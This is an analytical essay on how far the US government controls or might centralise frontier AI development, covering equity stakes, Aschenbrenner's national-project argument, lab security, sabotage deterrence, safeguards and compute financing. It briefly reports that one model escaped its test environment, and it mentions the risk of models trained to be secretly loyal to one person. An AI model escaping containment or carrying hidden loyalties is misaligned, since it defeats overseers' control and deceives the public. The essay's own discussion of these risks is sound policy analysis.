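Officials can influence AI companies without owning a stake in them. In November 2026, Nvidia's board dismissed Jensen Huang over alleged misconduct and reinstated him less than two weeks later, reportedly after heavy lobbying by the White House. The day after his return, Trump said it was "probably not too late" for the government to buy into Nvidia, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. He had also said he worried that a stake might expose the government to accusations of insider trading. Even without a stake, the US government is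 entitled to a share of the money from certain AI chip sales to China, under rules in force since January 2026.

Tad DeHaven, who studies these deals at the Cato Institute, objects that the government is supposed to be a neutral referee, but has a reason to favour a company it partly owns over that company's competitors. He also complains that the administration built its portfolio without legislation, whereas Congress approved the bank rescues of 2008. An Nvidia deal would add a personal conflict of interest, since Trump holds tens of millions of dollars of its shares. The White House says that outside institutions manage his investments independently.

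A government that owns part of a company it regulates has a conflict of interest. This is a serious problem in AI, because the government may have to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. If it owned part of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, Anthropic could reasonably suspect bias in any ruling against it. Under Altman's plan, the government would take the same share of every leading company, which would partly solve this problem. But the government would then profit from the whole industry's growth, which would give it a reason to oppose a pause in AI development.

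The Cato Institute opposes public ownership, but its *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40* (2026) includes some of the answers that supporters give. Bharat Ramamurti, an economic adviser to President Biden, thinks many of the stakes may turn out well for taxpayers. Other former Biden officials would replace Trump's improvised deals with a formal investment fund, and one of them, Daleep Singh, wants it to be accountable to Congress. Such a fund would address the complaint about missing legislation, and rules against political interference might also reduce favouritism. But the stricter those rules were, the less control over AI the government would gain from its stakes. If the aim is only to share the profits, a tax could do that without making the government a shareholder.

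Doug Farrar, who worked at the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, sees the government's growing stakes in the AI supply chain as leverage for a later president, "especially a Democrat who wants to seriously regulate this industry".

### Speeding AI up or holding it back

Farrar's comment explains why the purpose of government control matters as well as its degree. A president could use the same shares in a company to demand more military work or to make it delay a dangerous model. Priority orders could likewise speed up a frontier developer by getting it chips sooner, or slow it down by sending those chips to someone else.

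Amodei has resisted the Pentagon's demands while calling for regulation of all American frontier developers. These positions are consistent, although critics could accuse him of wanting government control only when it suits Anthropic. Hegseth wanted to remove limits on how the military uses AI, while Amodei is asking for more limits that would bind both Anthropic and its competitors.

| Move in 2026 | Place on the scale | Main purpose | Legal force |
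|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to use the Defense Production Act | Priority orders or stronger compulsion | Remove limits on military use | None; no order followed |
| Supply-chain designation | Procurement terms | Remove limits on military use | Binding for Pentagon work, under challenge in court |
| Public stakes of 5 or 50 per cent | Part-ownership | Share profits, with influence if the shares carry votes | Proposals |
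| White House Accord | Voluntary commitments | Make development safer | None |
| Super Intelligence Force | Below the scale, since it only advises | Keep the American lead and review risks | None over companies |
| Bans on superintelligence | Much stricter than reporting and testing rules | Stop one kind of AI | Would bind companies if Congress passed them |

The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* reported that Trump backed the White House Accord in September while rejecting calls for new regulation. The companies that signed the accord still make every decision about what to build and when to release it. The accord's outside audits can be useful if they uncover problems a company would rather hide, but the government cannot make the company act on the results.

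Days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a White House group separate from the Justice Department's task force with a similar name. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), its members include Hegseth and Vice President JD Vance, and it will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. Its report on the risks and opportunities of AI, and on what the federal government should do, is due within 120 days, around the start of February 2027.

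Officials said that the AI policy group under US intelligence chief Jay Clayton would leave the industry to manage most of the risk. The group's charter asks for ways to improve how the government responds to incidents using the government's existing powers, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Putting an intelligence chief in charge of AI policy still suggests the beginning of a mobilisation, and Clayton has spoken in those terms. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Trump could extend the group's work or move it to a permanent agency, so its report may matter more than its present powers.

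Proposals to ban superintelligence go much further than anything the administration has done. Under a ban, the state could forbid what several companies say they are trying to build. This would be strong control but not mobilisation, because the government would not be directing money or people towards a goal of its own. The government would need inspectors who could tell a forbidden project from an ordinary one. The White House uses "superintelligence" for all AI, so the law would also need a far more precise definition.

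Supporters of a ban are waiting for the Democrats to take control of Congress in January 2027, following their win in the November elections. A majority would let them hold hearings and bring the bills to a vote. But not every Democrat supports a ban, and Trump could veto one. He says that the United States has "a very big lead" and will keep it. Overriding a veto would require a two-thirds vote in both houses.

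## The argument for a single national project

No American official has yet forced AI companies to merge or taken one over. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the government would soon do something of the kind. He made the case in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Superintelligence is near. Aschenbrenner expected it by 2030.
2. It will decide military power. He thought it would probably make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and that a lead of a few months could decide a war.
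3. Private companies cannot protect it from spies. If China stole a model's weights, it would have its own copy of superintelligence.
4. Only a state can command it. No chief executive should control the most powerful weapon in the world, and ordinary regulation would be too slow to restrain one.
5. Therefore the US government will lead the development of superintelligence, and it should.

The conclusion is both a prediction and a recommendation, which need different support. The prediction depends on what officials believe. They could take over AI development because of a mistake, as they once built missiles to close a gap that did not exist, or leave it alone even if every premise is true. The recommendation depends on whether the premises are true and whether a government project would do better than the alternatives. Aschenbrenner called his main claim "not normative, but descriptive",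 and accepted that the government might run the project badly. But he also recommended the project, calling it the only sane option and wanting it to start early.

Aschenbrenner's "Project" is looser than the Manhattan Project. He imagined a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the big cloud providers, perhaps through defence contracts like those of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The companies would "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) merge, Congress would pay, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. After the emergency, companies could go back to developing civilian products. Aschenbrenner also has money at stake, since he founded an investment firm focused on AGI, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024).

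### The prediction so far

Aschenbrenner gave dates for much of this, so his forecast can be compared with events. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his warning about China, that American laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs "in the next 12-24 months".

| What Aschenbrenner expected | When | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Washington asks whether it needs a Manhattan Project for AGI | Around 2026–27 | Happened early: a congressional commission asked for one in November 2024 |
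| AI gives a frightening demonstration, such as hacking critical systems by itself | Before the project starts | Partly: OpenAI rated one model "Critical" for hacking, and another escaped from its test environment |
| China obtains key AGI breakthroughs | By mid-2026 | Not publicly known |
| Leading companies merge into a national effort | Late 2026 to 2028 | No: they still compete, and Anthropic listed its shares in November |
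| Congress provides trillions of dollars for chips and power | Late 2026 to 2028 | No: private money pays for most of it |
| The core researchers move to a secure site | Late 2026 to 2028 | No public sign of it |

The forecast still has two years to run, but events have not followed the path he described. He expected alarm about AI to set off a sudden, enormous government response, as Covid did in March 2020, when Congress approved spending worth more than 10 per cent of GDP within weeks. In 2026 there was plenty of alarm, but Washington responded with a voluntary accord and an advisory group. The Pentagon also stopped buying from one of the leading developers, which does not fit his forecast that they would be merged.

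Aschenbrenner could fairly answer that governments always act late. In 1941 an American committee ignored a British report on the atomic bomb for months before the full project began in December. But if delay is expected, government inaction fits his forecast as well as action does, at least until the end of 2028. His loose definition of The Project causes a similar problem, because if ordinary defence contracts count, it has arguably begun. A more useful test is whether the government decides what the leading developers train next, and in December 2026 it does not.

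### How near, and how decisive

Two months after the essays appeared, Kannegieter (2024) objected that their claim of imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. One weak point is that developers have improved their models partly by spending several times as much on each generation, which nobody can keep doing for long.

A slowdown in spending would delay superintelligence but might not prevent it. Suppose that growth in spending accounts for 40 per cent of the pace of progress, and better chips and methods account for the rest. If spending stopped growing, the remaining work would take 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7, times as long, so a goal three years away would take five. Aschenbrenner's timetable would then be wrong, but much of his argument would still hold, especially as secure data centres take years to build. The models of 2026 have also made the sceptics' position harder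 to defend than it was in 2024, although nobody has built superintelligence or can say how far away it is.

The military premise is more doubtful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (*Against racing to AGI*, 2025) question whether the first country to build AGI could dominate the others. They point out that if it could not, losing would be much less frightening, because the losers would have time to catch up. James Fearon's doubts about disarming a nuclear power support their view. Supporters of a national project can reply that AI could matter a great deal in war without letting anyone dominate the world. That is very plausible, but it is also true of aircraft, radar and satellites, which governments mostly buy from contractors.

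The argument also depends on there being a rival, and its supporters claim more about this than they can show. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) write that the race to superintelligence is "already on" and cite Chinese infrastructure plans worth about $250 billion after adjusting for local prices. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not think a race to AGI has begun, and the Chinese plans are not enough to show that they are wrong.

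### Electricity never had a Manhattan Project

Aschenbrenner thinks a government project becomes inevitable once officials see how much superintelligence matters to national security. Electricity is a good counterexample. Few technologies have done more for military power, since a country without electricity could hardly make tanks or missiles. Yet the United States never had a Manhattan Project for it. Private companies did most of the work of developing and spreading it, and the armed forces became one customer among many. Much the same is true of steel and computing.

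The government built some power stations, but it did not need to control the whole industry, because the military secrets were in the weapons rather than in power generation. A foreign engineer can know exactly how a power station works and still have no idea how to build a stealth bomber. The armed forces can buy ordinary inputs on the open market and keep only the last few steps of production secret. They could do the same with AI if a general-purpose model becomes a weapon only when someone combines it with secret data, tools and plans.

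The best answer to the electricity example is that a spy who steals the weights of a frontier model gets the product of the most expensive step. The rest can be cheap, since a few engineers can connect a model to useful tools within months. In this respect, weights are more like enriched uranium, the hardest part of an atomic bomb to make, than like electric current. A model that can already break into computer systems may need almost no further work to be dangerous. The thief would still need a large supply of chips to run it widely, but chips are also hard to obtain, and a government might want to control them too.

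This is a good reason for the state to guard weights and chips, but it does not show that the state must employ the researchers or choose what they train. One of Aschenbrenner's own historical examples, the B-29 bomber, falls between a state project and a private one. He says it cost more than the Manhattan Project. Boeing built it in partnership with the military, remained a separate company and later used what it had learned to make the 707 airliner.

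Cost might also push developers together without any government order. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, says rising costs may reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If training costs each developer $100 billion, two that split a $250 billion market equally would each take in $125 billion and still make a profit. Competition law also discourages monopolies.

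The electricity example cannot show that a national project is unlikely. It shows that military importance alone does not make one inevitable.

### Spies in the laboratories

Aschenbrenner's best-supported premise is that security is poor. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the company Gladstone AI, spent a year studying how a national superintelligence project might work. They interviewed more than 100 people, including researchers and executives at leading AI laboratories, intelligence professionals, former government hackers, data-centre builders and constitutional lawyers. They also toured data centres with former special forces operators to assess the sites' security.

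Harris and Harris concluded that Chinese intelligence had "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier laboratory. They reported several kinds of exposure:

- **Weights.** In an earlier investigation, laboratory insiders had told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models.
- **Equipment.** American data centres depend on Chinese-made components, many of which an attacker could use for spying or sabotage. Taiwan makes and packages most of the advanced chips.
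- **Staff.** Chinese intelligence can put pressure on researchers with family or money in China, including American citizens.
- **Management.** Executives at some laboratories had dismissed their own researchers' requests for better security. One researcher repeated a running joke that their employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on everything it did.

Former intelligence professionals said in interviews that they worried Chinese spies would notice when an American laboratory got close to superintelligence and copy what they needed. The spies would then quietly sabotage the laboratory while Chinese companies finished the work, so the American developers' speed would have helped China.

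"Almost certainly" is best read as a judgement, because most of the sources are anonymous and parts of the text are blacked out. People who worry about security are also probably more willing to talk about it. The public cases that Harris and Harris cite, such as that of a former Google engineer who passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms, show that the threat is real but not that spies are inside every laboratory. Harris and Harris also say most laboratories had improved their security somewhat.

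Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge gives some independent support in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He wrote that in 2024 no AI company had reached level 3 on RAND's five-level security scale. A developer at level 3 can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, while level 5 is meant to stop the most capable states.

It is much less clear that a single project is the remedy. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the company fully understood the danger but expected no serious punishment for bad security, and would fall behind if it slowed down to fix it. This was only his guess, but if he was right, a law holding every developer to the same security standard would remove the excuse of falling behind, and intelligence agencies could help several companies meet the standard.

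Forethought adds that a single project would probably be harder to steal from but would attract earlier and more determined attempts at theft. It would have fewer separate systems to guard, though a large enough project might have so many people and buildings that it was more exposed than several small ones. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed secrets from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union despite its security measures. The security case for merging therefore depends on whether the government could bring one project, but not three or four, up to the highest standard. Forethought's researchers doubt this, but admit that they are not security experts.

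### Who would command it

Aschenbrenner's case for state command rests largely on his distrust of the alternatives. He thought the head of a company with superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the US government. He wrote that special arrangements for governing AI companies had "collapsed the first time they were tested". He also rejected relying on several companies to keep superintelligence in check, just as nobody keeps nuclear weapons in check by giving several companies an arsenal each. He trusted the courts, the constitution and habits such as generals' refusal to obey illegal orders, which have long restrained the government's power.

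Those restraints depend on people, however. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner says that a chief executive would not need employees' help to seize power, because AI would already be doing most of their work. A president in charge of a national project could have the same advantage. Once AI systems do the work of analysts, officials and soldiers, there may be few people left who can refuse orders. This is probably the biggest weakness in his argument, since the automation that makes him fear companies also weakens the restraints he relies on against the state.

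Forethought's researchers worry most that a single project would concentrate power. When there are several developers, people outside any one of them have the skill and motive to expose its wrongdoing, such as training a model to be secretly loyal to one person. Competing companies also sell their best systems widely, which spreads the benefits and some of the power that comes with them. A single project would have less reason to sell its systems and would work more closely with the president. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that after a large enough burst of AI progress, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice.

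Private development does not solve the problem by itself, because one company could pull so far ahead that its competitors no longer restrained it, and voters cannot remove its chief executive. Forethought's researchers suggest limiting the leader's advantage. The government could make the leader sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best, and sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in method) used for its best. These rules would need a strong regulator, so Aschenbrenner is right that private companies cannot be left to manage superintelligence alone.

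### Why a bid for dominance invites sabotage

A project meant to give the United States a decisive advantage would also alarm every country that it might be used against. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make this objection in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state's bid for AI dominance would lead its rivals to sabotage it, and they call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It works like this:

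1. A state starts a project that could give it superintelligence before anyone else.
2. Its rivals expect the project either to put them at that state's mercy or to produce an AI that nobody can control.
3. They would rather stop the project than accept either outcome, so they prepare to sabotage it.
4. The state knows this and holds back.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how the sabotage could escalate, from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres or chip factories. States have done similar things before. The Allies sabotaged Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, and the United States and Israel used cyberattacks against Iran's.

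The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but sabotage, unlike nuclear retaliation, has to come before the project succeeds, so the saboteur must notice the project in time. Suppose a rival needs three months to recognise a dangerous project and one month to disable it. If the project can go from recognisable to unstoppable in two months, the rival would act too late, and its threat of sabotage would not be credible. MIRI, a research institute that wants to prevent the development of smarter-than-human AI, similarly argues in *Refining MAIM* that deterrence requires a stage of progress that rivals can detect and at which an attack would still prevent superintelligence.

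Detecting a rival's attempt to build superintelligence may be very difficult. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that *Superintelligence Strategy* underestimated this difficulty. Satellite photographs of a data centre would not reveal a better training method, so a government might miss a real attempt, or bomb a data centre that was only serving customers.

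Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend deterrence by arguing that powerful countries would probably threaten sabotage anyway. For them, the practical question is whether governments can agree on measures that make those threats stabilising. Critics have good reasons to doubt that such a system would reliably prevent superintelligence. But supporters of a national project can take little reassurance from those doubts, because a rival that cannot see clearly what the project is doing may attack sooner. Harris and Harris even want the American project to disrupt similar projects in hostile countries from the start, and they should expect those countries to consider doing the same.

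### One project or several

A single national project might still be worth these risks if it made AI development much safer. Forethought's researchers have examined this possibility in the most detail and found that the effects on racing are hard to predict. Merging American developers would end most of the competition between them. It would also pool their computing power, which could lengthen the lead over China and leave more time for precautions. But the merger could prompt China to pool its own resources, and bureaucracy could slow the American project. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause at the crucial moment.

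Competition between companies has some safety benefits too. Developers examine one another's models and publish safety research partly to look more responsible than their rivals.

Forethought tentatively concludes that a single project would probably be bad overall, mainly because it would concentrate power. It is much more confident that nobody should feel sure either way. It puts the chance of disaster from an AI with the wrong goals below 10 per cent, lower than many others do. Someone who thinks such a disaster more likely than not could accept Forethought's reasoning and still prefer a single project, if that project were really able to stop development.

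*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* favours a partnership between the US government, its allies and the main Western companies. Belfield ranked this design against private development and a purely national project, from 1 (best) to 3 (worst):

| | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legitimate** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Secure** | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| **Safe** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
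| **Avoids harmful racing** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Peaceful** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Hard to misuse** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Feasible** | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The private and national designs both total 16, and the allied one totals 10. But adding the ranks weights every quality equally, and even an excellent design is useless if nobody can set it up. Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies shared costs and work. He admits that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

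Allies have a good deal to offer. The Netherlands makes essential chip-making machines, Taiwan makes the chips, and Britain and Canada have skilled researchers. Belfield thinks that these countries could threaten to start their own project if Washington left them out, but that the threat would be weak because several depend on American military protection. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores a broader arrangement in which governments develop AGI together.

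Nick Bostrom, one of the philosophers behind the race model, would spread ownership of the companies more widely instead of merging them into a state project. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies build AGI and sell shares to people and governments around the world, including rivals such as China. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Foreign investors would then gain from the companies' success and have less reason to sabotage them.

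Bostrom's main argument is about fairness. Americans are about 4.2 per cent of the world's population, so a national project would give the other 95.8 per cent no ownership or influence. He uses the Gini coefficient to compare the designs. It runs from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to 1, when one person owns everything. If all Americans shared a national project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for ownership of the world's shares is 0.90 to 0.92. Ownership through the stock market would therefore be slightly less unequal, even though the poorest people could afford almost none of it.

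Foreigners could receive most of the profits but have almost no say in how the project is run. Bostrom suggests, purely as an illustration, that some shares could carry 1,000 votes and others one. If 1 per cent of the shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one, the holders of that 1 per cent would have about 91 per cent of the votes. China would also have to trust an American promise not to seize its shares when they became most valuable. Bostrom proposes treaties, data centres in several countries and remote switches that a group of governments could use to shut the project down, but a government might be reluctant to accept such a switch on its own territory.

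Anthropic's share listing moved the United States slightly closer to Bostrom's model. Even under this model, Bostrom expects that very fast progress would require company managers and government officials to work closely together, perhaps in a public-private partnership, so the model could gradually come to resemble Aschenbrenner's.

| | Speed | Security | Safety | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
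| **One national project** | Pools the most American computing power, but merging takes time | Strongest protection, but the most tempting target | Can pause without losing to a domestic rival; may provoke China | Very high |
| **Several private companies** | Already under way, with strong pressure to go fast | Weak, unless the government provides or requires better protection | Pressure to cut corners, which regulation could reduce | Lower, unless one company pulls far ahead |
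| **US-led allied partnership** | Slow to negotiate, but adds allied chips, energy and researchers | Better than companies, but more governments share the secrets | Several governments would check decisions | Shared, but mostly among rich democracies |
| **Open global investment** | Can start at once with existing companies | Similar to private companies, with more foreign involvement | Depends mainly on the host government's rules | Spreads profits better than control |

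None of the designs is best on everything. The national project's clearest advantage is security, while its worst weaknesses are that it concentrates power and risks provoking an attack. Regulation can make private companies more secure, but it is harder to see what could make a national project less powerful without defeating its purpose. On present evidence, this favours several closely regulated developers over merging them into one project.

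### Safeguards for a centralised project

If the government merged the developers anyway, the details would matter a great deal. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether it should. Drawing on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, she proposes seven safeguards:

- **Reporting.** Technical staff tell the leadership about dangerous abilities quickly, with protection for those who dissent.
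- **Pauses.** Development stops at agreed levels of risk, and either staff or leaders can call an emergency halt.
- **A board.** Technical experts have legal power to approve or block major decisions.
- **Audit.** Separate teams check how managers handle risk and estimate the chance of catastrophe.
- **Diplomacy.** A special division follows foreign projects and plans for crises such as a theft or a threatened attack.
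- **Verification.** Researchers develop ways to check whether countries are keeping an agreement to limit AI.
- **Limits on automated research.** The board decides how much authority AI systems get to speed up the project's own work.

Reports would be due at regular intervals, whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list, and after each set increase in effective compute. In 2025 OpenAI's own rules called for new tests at every twofold increase, Anthropic's at every fourfold and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold. Over a 64-fold increase, that would mean six, three and two rounds of tests respectively. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

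She also wants the project's leaders to be willing to give up on building AGI quickly if they find they cannot do it safely. That would be the hardest safeguard to keep, because Congress would have created the project to beat China and its leaders would owe their jobs to that goal. A board with binding powers might help, but Forethought's researchers ask what would stop a project with superintelligence from ignoring its limits. Several independent developers would at least retain some power to resist. Before a single project had anything worth seizing, its limits would need to be in law and people outside it would need to be able to enforce them.

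## What mobilisation would change in investment

A single project would bring money and chips under one authority. But private investors already put more into AI each year than the US government spent on the Manhattan Project or Apollo at their peaks, so public money would have to buy something that private money does not. In July 2025 Berg and Ho estimated that by the end of 2027 a project on Apollo's scale could train a model with about 2 × 10^29 arithmetic operations, roughly two years sooner than the existing trend would allow.

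### From dollars to a training run

Berg and Ho did the calculation in two ways. The first starts with money:

1. The project spends $244 billion a year for three years, four-fifths of it on hardware.
2. In the first year each dollar buys 22 billion operations a second, the rate for Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. The rate improves by 30 per cent a year.
3. All the chips work on one model for 100 days, at 40 per cent of their top speed. Less precise arithmetic doubles that speed.
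4. The result is about 1.2 × 10^29 operations.

The second method starts with chips. Berg and Ho extended the trend in Nvidia's sales, multiplied by the American share of the world's AI compute, and estimated that the United States would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s. They estimated that a 100-day training run on all of them would take about 3 × 10^29 operations. An H100 does about 10^15 operations a second, so using the speed and precision from the first method gives a total nearer 1.9 × 10^29, close to their headline figure. Such a run would be about 10,000 times as large as the one that produced GPT-4.

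The second method shows why the source of the money matters less than it seems. The 27 million chips are those American companies were already on course to buy, for about $230 billion a year. In this estimate, the project hardly adds to the country's stock of chips and mostly concentrates it on one model.

### Pooling or new money

Compute for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so a two-year lead would require about 16 times as much compute. Berg and Ho thought that pooling developers' compute would by itself gain about one year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five American developers together used the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. OpenAI, probably the largest user, had 1.7 million, so pooling would have given it about 3.5 times as much compute, or nearly a year's growth.

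A government could pool more compute than the developers' own share. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That is roughly 14 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by then, according to its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

With fourfold growth, multiplying compute by m gains ln(m) ÷ ln(4) years:

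| Change | Multiple | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Add $244 billion to a year's AI spending of about $1 trillion | 1.24 | 2 months |
| Pool the five developers' compute | 3.5 | 11 months |
| Pool everything the five cloud companies own | 8 | 18 months |
| Berg and Ho's full project | 16 | 24 months |

The first row assumes that an extra dollar buys as much as the last one did, but it would probably buy less because chip factories cannot expand immediately. The price of renting AI chips had already risen about 30 per cent by May 2026. New money would matter far more if one developer got all of it, since OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute that year. The gain would then again come mainly from concentration.

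A project that pooled chips already in use would also take them away from paying users, whose money helps to buy more. OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 to serve customers, and much of Google's and Meta's compute runs cloud services and recommends posts and adverts.

The second year of the gain that Berg and Ho estimate is less certain than the first. Their one-year figure for pooling assumes that the largest training run keeps its usual share of a developer's compute. To gain the second year, the project would have to give one run a much larger share. Berg and Ho warn that developers first need smaller trial runs, which take time no matter how many chips they have.

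Public money could become more important later. Anthropic and OpenAI have been expanding faster than the industry by taking a growing share of the world's compute, but within a few years they may have little share left to gain. Epoch AI calculates that total AI spending would then have to more than double each year for them to keep growing fourfold annually. If spending were $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to pass $2 trillion in 2028, about eight times the yearly budget of Berg and Ho's project. A government could keep funding growth for a while after private investors became unwilling to, but even an Apollo-sized programme could not sustain that pace.

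### Electricity and priority

Berg and Ho calculated that 27 million H100-equivalents would draw 7.4 gigawatts. The largest AI data centre in November 2026 was the one Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1.04 gigawatts for computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Microsoft's site in Wisconsin should reach 2.26 gigawatts in 2028, the most of any planned site that Epoch tracks. The five largest planned sites would have 9.1 gigawatts combined, but at separate locations.

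The 7.4 gigawatts looks too low. OpenAI's Abilene site in Texas had about 0.82 gigawatts in November, and Epoch AI had projected it would hold the equivalent of a million H100s by then. At that rate, the equivalent of 27 million H100s would need about 22 gigawatts. Newer chips use less power for the same computing capacity, but even the ratio planned for Meta's Hyperion site in 2028 (1.63 gigawatts for the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s) implies about 12 gigawatts before cooling. Berg and Ho seem to have assumed that chips working at 40 per cent of their top speed use 40 per cent of their power, but a site needs enough capacity for the full load.

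This weakens their conclusion that electricity would not hold the project back. They noted that companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, which would cover 7.4 gigawatts but not 12. They also suggested expanding the Homer City site in Pennsylvania with electricity from nearby plants. Supplying 7.4 gigawatts there would take about 6 per cent of the state's generating capacity, and supplying 12 would take about 16 per cent. The project could reduce this demand by spreading the training run over several sites, though that is technically harder.

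Electricity is also where the state could help most, because the main constraint is time. Berg and Ho put the cost of 7.4 gigawatts of gas power at about $8 billion, or 3 per cent of one year's budget, but plants of more than 3 gigawatts have typically taken about five years to build. Priority orders could move a project to the front of the queue for turbines, and officials could speed up permits. Neither costs the Treasury much, but other customers would wait longer for equipment or lose some of their supply.

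### Ways to pay

A government that wants more of something can finance it in several ways:

- **Direct appropriation.** Congress votes the money and an agency spends it. The public can see the cost, but Congress can cut it the following year.
- **Advance purchase.** The government promises to buy a fixed amount at an agreed price once a company can deliver, as it did with Covid vaccines. The company still has to raise the money and build.
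- **Loan guarantee.** The government promises to repay lenders if the borrower cannot. Lenders then charge less interest and lend more. The guarantee costs little unless the borrower fails.
- **Government ownership with a contractor.** The government pays for a plant and keeps it, while a company runs it for a fee. Tennessee Eastman ran a uranium plant at Oak Ridge in this way.

In its 2025 memo to the president, the Special Competitive Studies Project proposed a national infrastructure bank that would offer cheap loans, guarantees and equity investments for large AGI projects. The bank was meant to attract private capital and reduce the need for federal money. Private capital arrived without it, so such a bank might now mostly lower borrowing costs for companies that would have built anyway.

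### A $10 billion data centre

Suppose a company builds a data centre for $10 billion, with $3 billion from shareholders and $7 billion from lenders. Soon after it opens, demand collapses, and the owner can sell the building and chips for only $4 billion. Somebody has to bear a loss of $6 billion. The method of finance decides who does, ignoring interest and running costs:

| | Who pays to build | Who owns it | Shareholders lose | Lenders lose | Government loses or pays |
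|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Private finance** | Shareholders $3bn, lenders $7bn | Company | $3bn | $3bn | Nothing |
| **Advance purchase of $3bn of computing time** | Shareholders $3bn, lenders $7bn | Company | $3bn | Nothing | $3bn, but it gets the computing time |
| **Loan guarantee** | Shareholders $3bn, lenders $7bn | Company | $3bn | Nothing | $3bn |
| **Loan guarantee with more borrowing** | Shareholders $1.5bn, lenders $8.5bn | Company | $1.5bn | Nothing | $4.5bn |
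| **Government ownership** | Government $10bn | Government | Nothing | Nothing | $6bn |

If demand fails, the advance purchase and the first guarantee cost the government the same. If demand holds up, the government still pays $3 billion for its computing time under the purchase, but pays nothing under the guarantee. If the company never finishes the data centre, the purchase costs nothing, but the guarantee could cost a great deal. An advance purchase therefore suits a government that needs the computing power, but makes little sense for one that only wants to support the industry.

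With a guarantee, shareholders also keep all the profit if the data centre succeeds. In the version with more borrowing, they invest only half as much of their own money, so they have more reason to take risks. Government ownership exposes taxpayers to the largest loss but also entitles them to whatever the data centre earns.

### What Washington has funded

By late 2026 the federal government had done very little of this for frontier AI. Its most prominent civilian programme is the Genesis Mission, which is meant to double the productivity of American science within a decade. Companies have pledged $2.5 billion in computing power, model access and similar help, on top of about $5 billion from federal agencies, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

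Congress has been less generous. For the 2027 fiscal year, the White House wanted $1.2 billion for a new Energy Department office for AI and quantum computing, which would oversee the mission. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026) explains that the money would have come from unspent infrastructure funds. The House Appropriations Committee left the money out of its bill in April. In November, the Senate committee proposed a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices. That is less than a twentieth of the cost of the $10 billion data centre and under 1 per cent of what OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026. Neither bill had become law by late November, and the department was operating on the previous year's budget.

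Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who leads the mission, told FedScoop, "We are limited by funding." He said the mission could not succeed on the scale he wanted unless Congress adopted it as its own.

The Department of Energy had chosen 297 projects by the end of the Genesis Mission's first year, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). In October it awarded $159 million to 12 of the larger ones, an average of about $13 million each, which is too little to train a frontier model. In two of these projects, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*, Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a computer model of a fusion device and the University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold.

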